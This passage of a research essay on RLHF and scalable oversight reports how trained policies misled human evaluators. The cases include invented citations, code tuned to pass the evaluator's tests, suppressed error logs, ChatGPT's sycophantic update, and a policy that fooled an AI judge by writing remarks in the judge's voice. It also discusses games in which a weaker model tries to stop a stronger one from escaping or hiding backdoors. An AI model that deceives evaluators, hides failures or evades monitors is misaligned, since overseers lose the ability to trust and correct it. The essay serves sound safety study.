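| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, at least in programming, where the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

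The trained policies had become better at hiding their errors. In the reading task, they invented more convincing quotations and statistics. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that readers can tell invented references from real ones only by checking them. In programming, the trained policy wrote more tangled code, so the students relied on tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test, as the original policy's wrong programs usually did.

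Fresh labels from these evaluators would not have corrected the policies, because the evaluators approved of the trained policies' outputs more often than the original policies' outputs. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this policy had no incentive to explain its answers well, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Their approval was therefore a poor guide to which kind of training had worked.

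### How far the experiment generalizes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup produced much of this result. During training on the reading task, the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which left out the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

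They then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and added written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. With the newer model and the original truncation, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline did not depend on the truncation alone.

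Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that truncation is common in popular training software. Their critics answered that the human judges in the earlier research they cited had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions.

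The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers in the reading task, but it affects the programming result less. About a third of the programming problem statements were cut off, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

The measurements of human judgment also remain valid. Evaluators with access to the passage accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether their 72% accurate policy's errors had become more convincing. But their result suggests that a policy is less likely to learn to be persuasive instead of accurate when it can find the right answer and its evaluator can check it.

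### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

A policy can also exploit what evaluators cannot see. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged the hand from flat images, and it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

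Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the theory of such cases. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator considers what could have produced those observations, gives each possibility $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$, and judges by the average value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

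With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly, apart from a constant. The best policy under that reward produces the work that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best work.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program that depends on it. The user sees only a log. The assistant can run the second installation normally, which logs any failure, or suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the log silent. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying at all 0. A user who sees a silent log can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt, and if they think the two are equally likely, they value the log at −3. The user therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, even though its true value is lower.

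Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The evaluator overestimates the trained policy's work by more than it would overestimate the truly best policy's, which makes the trained policy look better. The policy would have no incentive to hide failures if the user believed that more than five in six silent logs conceal one.

But a user's suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. Suppose the second installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after the first. A user who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the silent log at −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. The assistant then learns to attempt the installation anyway, to avoid being suspected of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the policy gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. They prove that if neither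 the best-looking policy nor the truly best policy is optimal by the other's standard, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

More silent logs wouldn't help the user, because they all look the same. If the user knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, the errors would cancel out and the best-looking policy would also be the best one. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a user with such knowledge would hardly need to look at the log.

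A training method could instead correct for the evaluator's beliefs, if developers knew them. In four small simulations, this produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. It failed in the fourth because some information was missing from the labels. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages are suppressed, so developers can't learn from comparisons how much the user values one over the other, even if they know the user's beliefs perfectly.

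### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, user feedback contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

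The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

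Before launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Most of OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings from that trial were on-policy labels, yet they favored a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. The engagement gains Meta measured over many versions of its chatbot characters raise a similar doubt, because people can use a product more without being better off.

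The quick reversal also supports Greenblatt's expectation that companies will notice and fix visible failures. OpenAI recognized the problem after two days of monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback. Sycophancy was easy enough to recognize once people looked for it across many conversations, but a subtle error in a long technical argument might not be.

### Why faster labeling doesn't help

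The argument for fresh labels depends on labelers recognizing an exploit when they see it. In the example of the three answers, if labelers spotted the flaw in the persuasive answer half the time instead of a quarter, that answer would win 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of comparisons with the correct one. The same strong training would then raise accuracy to 99.9% instead of lowering it to 19.5%. A moderate number of labels is enough if labelers spot the flaw more than 37.5% of the time, but no number is enough if they spot it less often than that.

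Labelers' ability to detect errors depends on the capability gap between them and the policy. Detection can fall because the policy takes on work the labelers understand less well, or because it gets better at making errors look right. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after it. The evaluators were equally skilled in both cases, and only the policy had changed. Collecting the same judgments faster would not have changed either figure.

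### Slower or better-paid labelers

More time would probably have fixed much of the problem in the reading task. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed, but evaluators had only three. People without a time limit had already answered the same questions well enough that their answers defined the correct ones. When lack of time causes the errors, developers can get better labels by paying more for each one.

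Higher pay alone may help less than more time or skill. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment already earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the researchers had screened out careless applicants. But the experiment didn't vary pay, time or skill, so it can't show how much each would help.

Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They therefore class mistakes from haste or inattention as fixable within RLHF, but regard people's inability to judge difficult work and their vulnerability to being misled as fundamental limits of the method. Hiring experts helps only until the policy's work becomes too hard for them as well.

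### Judging after the consequences appear

Labelers might judge advice better after seeing how it turned out. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with shopping chatbots. The chatbot had information on the features of three products, and the customer had to ask for it. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model played the customer during training. Then 200 people tried the chatbots and rated the service from 1 to 5, before and after learning how their purchase had turned out.

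| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

When people rated the chatbots immediately, they could not distinguish the one that helped them from the one that misled them, and collecting more immediate ratings would not have helped. Ratings made after the outcome clearly separated the two. This is strong evidence that delayed judgments can correct labeling error when the consequences are easy to see.

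In the study, customers immediately learned the one fact that settled the matter, but many consequences take years to become visible or never do. Even in the study, customers who bought nothing learned nothing new, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have found out. Waiting for real consequences also increases the latency in Christiano's low-stakes argument, because the policy keeps acting on old feedback in the meantime.

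Simulating the outcomes avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome of a given choice. But the chatbot still influences which choice the customer makes, so if the simulator overrates some product, training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

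### Labelers who may answer "I don't know"

Allowing labelers to abstain could keep many bad labels out of the data. Suppose, in the three-answer example, that labelers who miss the flaw sometimes realize they can't judge and abstain. If they do so at least 44% of the time, the correct answer wins most of the remaining comparisons, even though nobody has become better at finding the flaw.

This works only if people know when they can't judge an answer reliably. After training in the reading task, evaluators more often declared wrong answers correct with complete confidence. In programming, they mostly chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. But the pay scheme discouraged them from admitting doubt. A student who thought a program had an even chance of being correct could expect $5 for claiming certainty and only $2 for answering "unsure". The experiment is therefore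 weak evidence of how often people would abstain if admitting doubt paid as well as claiming certainty.

Gleave considered abstention one of the better arguments for Greenblatt's view. A reward model that can abstain only has to reproduce human judgments on outputs people can judge, and return "I don't know" for the rest, including outputs designed to fool it. He thought this was still hard, because detecting such outputs is difficult, but probably easier than judging every output correctly.

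When no labeler can find the flaw in a persuasive wrong answer, abstaining keeps the labels from favoring it, but they don't favor the correct answer either. If developers give a low reward to answers that labelers are unsure about, the policy will learn to avoid correct work that people find hard to check. To train the policy on such work, developers would need to help labelers judge it, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

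## What each position implies about scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems that they could not supervise well enough alone. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This definition fits the argument that people cannot judge the outputs, so assistance must make their labels more accurate. One can call this the *quality argument* for scalable oversight. The *quantity argument* is that people can judge the outputs but don't have time to judge enough of them, so assistance must increase the number of labels.

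### When people could judge the work but lack the time

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers the quantity argument more central. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that take very many actions. People would understand any one of these actions if they investigated it for long enough, but it is impractical to spend that long on every action. For example, when an AI submits a change to a large program, a reviewer has to learn what the change is for, how the surrounding code works and what the AI's tests cover. The reviewer needs to know only how good the change is and whether it does harm, not what the best possible change would be.

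Developers have to decide how much human time to spend checking each action, which determines how subtle a flaw they can catch. Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people. Spending a whole project's budget on checking one of these models' actions would almost certainly reveal what was wrong with it, but the amount normally spent on one action might not.

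A simple formula, with made-up numbers, separates the two arguments. Suppose that labelers who spend $t$ minutes on an output find its flaw with probability

$$d(t) = q\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

where $q$ is the share of flaws they would find with unlimited time and $\tau$ sets how long the search takes. In the example of the persuasive wrong answer, labels favor the correct answer only if labelers spot the flaw more than 37.5% of the time. With $q = 1$ and $\tau = 60$, they spot it 15% of the time in ten minutes and 39% in thirty. A thousand hours of work therefore buys either 6,000 labels that on balance favor the wrong answer or 2,000 that narrowly favor the correct one. An assistant that points out suspicious passages and cuts $\tau$ to 20 minutes would raise the ten-minute figure to 39% as well. But if $q$ is 0.3, no amount of time is enough, and only an assistant that raises $q$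 can help.

Shlegeris notes that when an action is so subtle that finding a flaw in it would take more resources than the entire project, it makes no difference whether people could find the flaw in principle.

Labelers can thus make errors because they have too little time or because they lack ability. Too little time probably caused many of the errors in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

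Label efficiency also affects how accurate the labels can be. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. Asghari and colleagues' method matched ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels. At that ratio, labelers could spend 50 minutes on each output instead of five for the same total cost. In the formula (with $q = 1$ and $\tau = 60$), this raises detection from 8% to 57%. The technical progress Greenblatt expects would therefore also reduce some labeling errors, but only up to the limit set by $q$.

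Shlegeris distinguishes throughput, the number of labels a budget buys, from latency, the delay before a label arrives. Slower judgments increase latency, which makes online training less effective, and an agent may have to wait while someone reviews a potentially catastrophic action.

### Which premises lead to which argument

The argument that policies outrun their labelers supports the quantity argument for scalable oversight, which is that labelers need help to produce labels faster. The quantity argument assumes that the supply of labels grows more slowly than optimization and that developers won't wait for more labels. It can hold even if every label is right. In the example of the company that collects 10,000 labels a week, labelers would need assistance that made them 6 or 15 times as productive for the company to finish 20,000 training steps in one week. If each generation of policies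 also exploited a refitted reward model twice as fast as the last, labelers' productivity would have to double every generation.

Someone who accepts the argument for fresh labels will see much less need for scalable oversight. If reward models learn from corrections in time and at an acceptable cost, faster labeling saves money but isn't necessary for training to work.

The argument for fresh labels assumes that labelers recognize exploits, and it gives no reason to expect that they will keep doing so as the work gets harder. Someone who accepts it therefore still needs the quality argument.

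| | People can judge the outputs | People can't judge the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels keep up with training** | Ordinary RLHF is enough | Assistance must improve the labels |
| **Labels fall behind** | Assistance must multiply the labels | Assistance must do both |

Greenblatt's more recent complaints concern the right-hand column. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that models hardly seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing. This is one researcher's impression, and poor labels are only one possible cause, but it fits the view that training works well only where someone can tell good work from bad.

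### Work that people cannot judge

Christiano worked on RLHF partly so that researchers could get to the problem of evaluation quality. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions by their expected consequences, then train it to take actions that they rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate. He also worried about a model that behaves well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and RLHF showed that it could be done. Christiano adds that much of the earlier research on alignment is necessary only if RLHF needs a prohibitive number of labels.

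He wanted to go on to *iterated amplification*, in which an evaluator splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. A new model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of it then help with still harder questions. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Recursive reward modeling* uses models trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones.

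Christiano points out that debate and recursive reward modeling build directly on RLHF, since both learn a reward from an expensive overseer. Solving the quality problem with these methods therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Greenblatt and Gleave. A labeler who has to read a debate as well as the output takes longer on each label, so label efficiency matters even more. Christiano was also too optimistic about how soon these methods would work. He expected debate and similar methods to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

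Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, describes the problem of scalable oversight as classification without an answer key. One example from his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) is deciding whether an agent harmed anyone over a long series of actions. He hopes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, a person can judge an assistant's criticism of an answer more easily than the answer itself, and a second assistant can make judging the criticism easier still.

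The alternative is to train a model on tasks that people can judge and hope that what it learns carries over to the rest. If it does, labelers might not need help. Leike reports an OpenAI experiment that trained a larger model on a small model's labels. The larger model became clearly more accurate than the small one on a range of language tasks, but barely improved on it at reward modeling. Leike takes this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale once people are less capable than the models they train, though he cautions that people's mistakes may be easier or harder for a reward model to overcome than a small model's.

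In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced. His colleague Evan Hubinger made the same judgment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that help from models was already useful for reading long transcripts, but only because there was so much to read. In their view, then, the quantity argument already applied at the end of 2025, but the quality argument did not yet.

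However, they were describing what expert researchers can do, and a labeler with a few minutes per output reaches the limit sooner. Reviewers also don't know when they have missed a flaw, so their feeling that they understand a model's work is weak evidence that they do. Leike reports that he and his colleagues devoted much of their scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard tasks without clear-cut answers, but made little progress. Their best guess is that the tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which left their methods little to improve.

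Progress is also hard to measure on work that nobody can judge. Anthropic's 2022 experiments used tasks at which specialists succeeded but unaided non-specialists and the models of the time failed, so the specialists could supply the right answers. Such tests stop working once no specialist can supply those answers. Leike suggests putting a flaw into an answer and checking whether evaluators prefer the original. This requires no answer key, but the inserted flaws may not resemble the ones a policy would produce.

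### How success depends on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They selected 14 language models and had them play games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini* from getting away with something. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess: $E_G$ for its play as a Guard and $E_H$ for its play as a Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

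$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with an equal rating wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, which they measured by each model's Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slope of the line shows how much general ability helps in each role.

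| Game | The Guard's task | Who benefits from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Only the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | Mostly Guards | 9.4% |

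The figure for Debate is hardly better than the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

These estimates allow for a chain of evaluators. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger, which then counts as trusted and oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed. Suppose that one point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that a Guard has an edge of $e$ points over a Houdini of equal general ability. A chain of $n$ steps across a general gap of $\Delta$ points then succeeds with probability

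$$\Big(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - e)/400}\Big)^{-n}$$

For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives these results:

| Guard's edge at equal ability | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 5% (one step) |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% (two steps) |
| 600 points | 64% | 79% (three steps) |

Chaining overseers helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally capable, which is close to Leike's hope that evaluation is easier than generation. Without that advantage, each added step is only another point where oversight can fail.

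The percentages for a 400-point gap are uncertain. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart, and the estimates extend the fitted lines well beyond that. They also assume that the lines never level off and that the steps of a chain are independent. If each model passes its blind spots on to the next, the true chance of success could be quite different.

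The slopes within the tested range are more informative. In Debate and Wargames, a Houdini's general ability made almost no difference, which fits Wang's finding that the judge's accuracy predicted the depth of exploitation better than the capability gap did. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no worse at noticing a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

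The Houdinis were all following prompts, and none had been trained against a Guard. A policy in RLHF gets thousands of attempts to learn what its evaluator overlooks, so it might do better against that evaluator than we would expect from its general rating. But the games are harsher than RLHF in another respect, because a single wrong judgment seldom matters in RLHF. Independent errors average out over many comparisons, so a judge's error rate matters less for training than whether the policy can find a kind of output that the judge usually gets wrong.

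### Assistants can be exploited too

Gleave objected in 2023 that the assistants are themselves learned models. They have exploitable errors, and training rewards the policy for finding them. An assistant can protect a person only from tricks that it notices. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of exploitation as high for debate and recursive reward modeling, the same rating it gives RLHF.

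Giving the evaluator more time to compute may not solve this. Go programs improve on a neural network's first judgment by searching ahead, much as amplification improves on a model's judgment by consulting copies of it. KataGo defeated one early attack by searching only 32 positions. But the attack that captures ring-shaped groups still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, thousands of times more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

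In a comment under Gleave and colleagues' post about Go, Greenblatt argued that exploits in recursive oversight and debate, as in ordinary RLHF, only mean that developers need human labels more often. Gleave replied that people can't supply corrective labels when outputs are too complex for them to judge.

Gleave's reply is convincing for the quality argument but not for the quantity argument. If people can judge any output given enough time, developers can pay for a few thorough reviews, compare them with the assistant's judgments, and retrain the assistant where it was wrong, so Greenblatt's answer still works. If nobody can judge the output without the assistant, developers have no independent label to compare with the assistant's judgment, and its prediction errors become errors in the labels.

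Suppose an assistant raises the share of persuasive errors that labelers catch from 25% to 60%, but gives false reassurance about one unusual kind of error, which labelers catch only 10% of the time. If labelers who miss a flaw prefer the persuasive answer 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, they now prefer answers with ordinary persuasive errors to the correct answer in 32% of comparisons, and answers with the unusual kind in 72%. Training removes the ordinary errors and spreads the unusual ones, and labelers using the assistant approve of the result in every new round.

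The danger is smaller if the assistant only points to evidence that a person can check. A critic that quotes a faulty line of code may overlook other faults, but it will have trouble convincing a programmer of a bug that isn't there. Amplification by imitation also gives the policy less incentive to exploit flaws, because each new model is trained to copy answers, not to get high scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of this method as medium, since one bad answer to a sub-question can still corrupt the answers that depend on it.

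Larger assistants won't automatically be harder to fool. FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that models trained only on ordinary data gained little robustness from size, while models also trained on attacks showed clear gains as they grew. Developers can train assistants on attacks too, but they need to know the right response to each one, and they don't know it for work that nobody can judge.

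Another option is to combine evaluators. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* suggests releasing a system only if unaided people and people with AI assistance both conclude it is safe. If each process misses 10% of dangerous systems and the misses are independent, together they miss 1%, but if both miss the same systems, the second check adds nothing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that outputs from AI models may be more correlated than people's work because the models share weights, data and training methods. It also predicts that the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

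### Assistants that can say "I don't know"

Gleave thought the best reply to his objection was to let the assistant abstain, as a reward model could. Scalable oversight methods already have to handle people who say "I don't know" about many outputs, so amplification or debate could work on the questions the assistant left open. He expected reliable abstention to be easier to build than full robustness, which he suspected was impossible.

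An exploit that makes the assistant abstain takes up expert time but doesn't corrupt the reward. Suppose an assistant judges 10,000 outputs a week and abstains on 5% of them. If an expert needs half an hour for each, the 500 abstentions take 250 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for judging everything. A sudden rise in abstentions would also be a warning to developers that the policy was producing outputs unfamiliar to the assistant.

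For this to work, the assistant has to abstain reliably even while a policy trains against it. Catching 99% of exploits isn't enough if training then makes the other 1% common. Developers could retrain the assistant on exploits it missed. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, detecting exploitation and learning from it is easier than preventing it altogether. But retraining also gives the policy some influence over the assistant's training data.

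Abstention protects best against exploits that look strange, such as Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh", but the fluent wrong solutions that policies learned to write in Wang's experiment look normal. To abstain on them, an assistant has to identify ordinary-looking work whose correctness it can't judge, which may be nearly as hard as judging the work.

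## Does assisted judging hold up when a policy trains against it?

An assistant that can't judge a whole piece of work may still find one mistake in it and point it out to the judge. Debate trains a model to do this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The copies learn by playing against each other, as Go programs do.

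OpenAI explained the idea in 2018 with a question about where to go on vacation. If a model that has done the research recommends Alaska, a person can't easily tell whether that is the best choice. A second model that disagrees can narrow the dispute to simpler and simpler facts, such as whether a passport would arrive in time, until the person can settle it directly.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can settle questions in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't cover what happens when debaters learn to exploit a judge's errors.

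### One step of debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested debate as a training method. One model is both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role.

1. The solver receives a math problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
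3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but neither role's private reasoning, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared weights using examples from both roles.

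If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always sum to 1, so any increase in the critic's reward lowers the solver's by the same amount.

Developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. The critic's job is to improve the training signal. The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the critic to an attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. By this standard, a critic that lies is still doing its job if the solver's answers improve.

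In the ideal case, the solver learns to write the answer that best survives the strongest critique:

$$\max_y \min_c J(y, c)$$

where $J(y, c)$ is the probability that the judge accepts answer $y$ after reading critique $c$. Some made-up acceptance rates show how this can change what training rewards.

| | Correct answer | Persuasive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 80% | 90% |
| Critique that exposes real flaws | 75% | 30% |
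| Critique that also bluffs successfully | 20% | 10% |
| Critique that always wins | 0% | 0% |

Without a critique, training favors persuasive wrong answers over correct ones. A critique that exposes real flaws reverses this. If the critic bluffs by claiming flaws that don't exist, the judge rejects most correct answers, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the solver can keep improving. If the critic gets the judge to reject every answer, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the solver can't learn from it.

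### Why the help might grow with the policy

Human labelers don't become more skilled when the policy does, and in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment they caught fewer errors after the policy was trained. A critic that shares the policy's weights improves along with it. Those weights also encode whatever tricks the solver has learned, and the critic gets more reward for exposing them. Because the critic trains on the current solver's answers at every step, it doesn't fall out of date as a reward model does between labeling rounds.

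But greater capability helps both the writer and the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticize. A more capable critic can also mislead the judge more skillfully, and if the model can't recognize a flaw, it will miss it both as writer and as critic.

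Experiments in which the debaters had not trained against the judge are mildly encouraging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that judges became more accurate as debaters became more capable. Engels and colleagues found that the debaters' general ability made almost no difference to the judge's success.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. However, the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters had to defend, and half of those answers were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a policy to give better answers.

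### An experiment with a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues let the policy choose its own answers. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

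The baseline used the same judge without a critic. A third version rewarded the policy for matching the correct answer, which gave an approximate upper limit. In the other two, the researchers used correct answers only to measure progress.

They measured the judge's accuracy with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

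$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{(p_1 - p_0)\,(q_1 - q_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of correct and of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of accepted and of rejected solutions that are correct. This form of the formula holds for a judge that does no worse than chance. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 600 of those and 60 of the 300 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.64 and is right 84% of the time. If the policy learns to fool the judge into accepting 240 wrong solutions, along with 680 correct ones, the MCC falls to 0.29. The judge is still right 74% of the time because most solutions are correct.

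In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Rewards kept rising, but the policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell. With the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

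$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between the judge alone and correct answers. This share is uncertain, because the upper limit comes from a single run. At the low end of that run's estimated range (75.85%), the share would be about 66%. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure pools four, with slightly different settings. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this is overconfident, since it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

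They rightly consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. Developers would use an AI judge where they have no correct answers, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

But debate also trained the solver more slowly. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. This could explain some of the delay before any decline, and they report no baseline run at the lower rate. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy under debate leveled off about 40% of the way through training, at a level the baseline never reached, and held for the rest of the run.

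### How the baseline policy fooled the judge

The baseline policy learned to write parts of its solution as if the judge or an opponent were speaking. About 90% of solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also learned to sound authoritative, skip steps, and declare that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

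In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the letters that remain. The policy reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would come next, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. It then added remarks, written as if by the opponent and the judge, that the logic was sound. The judge accepted the answer.

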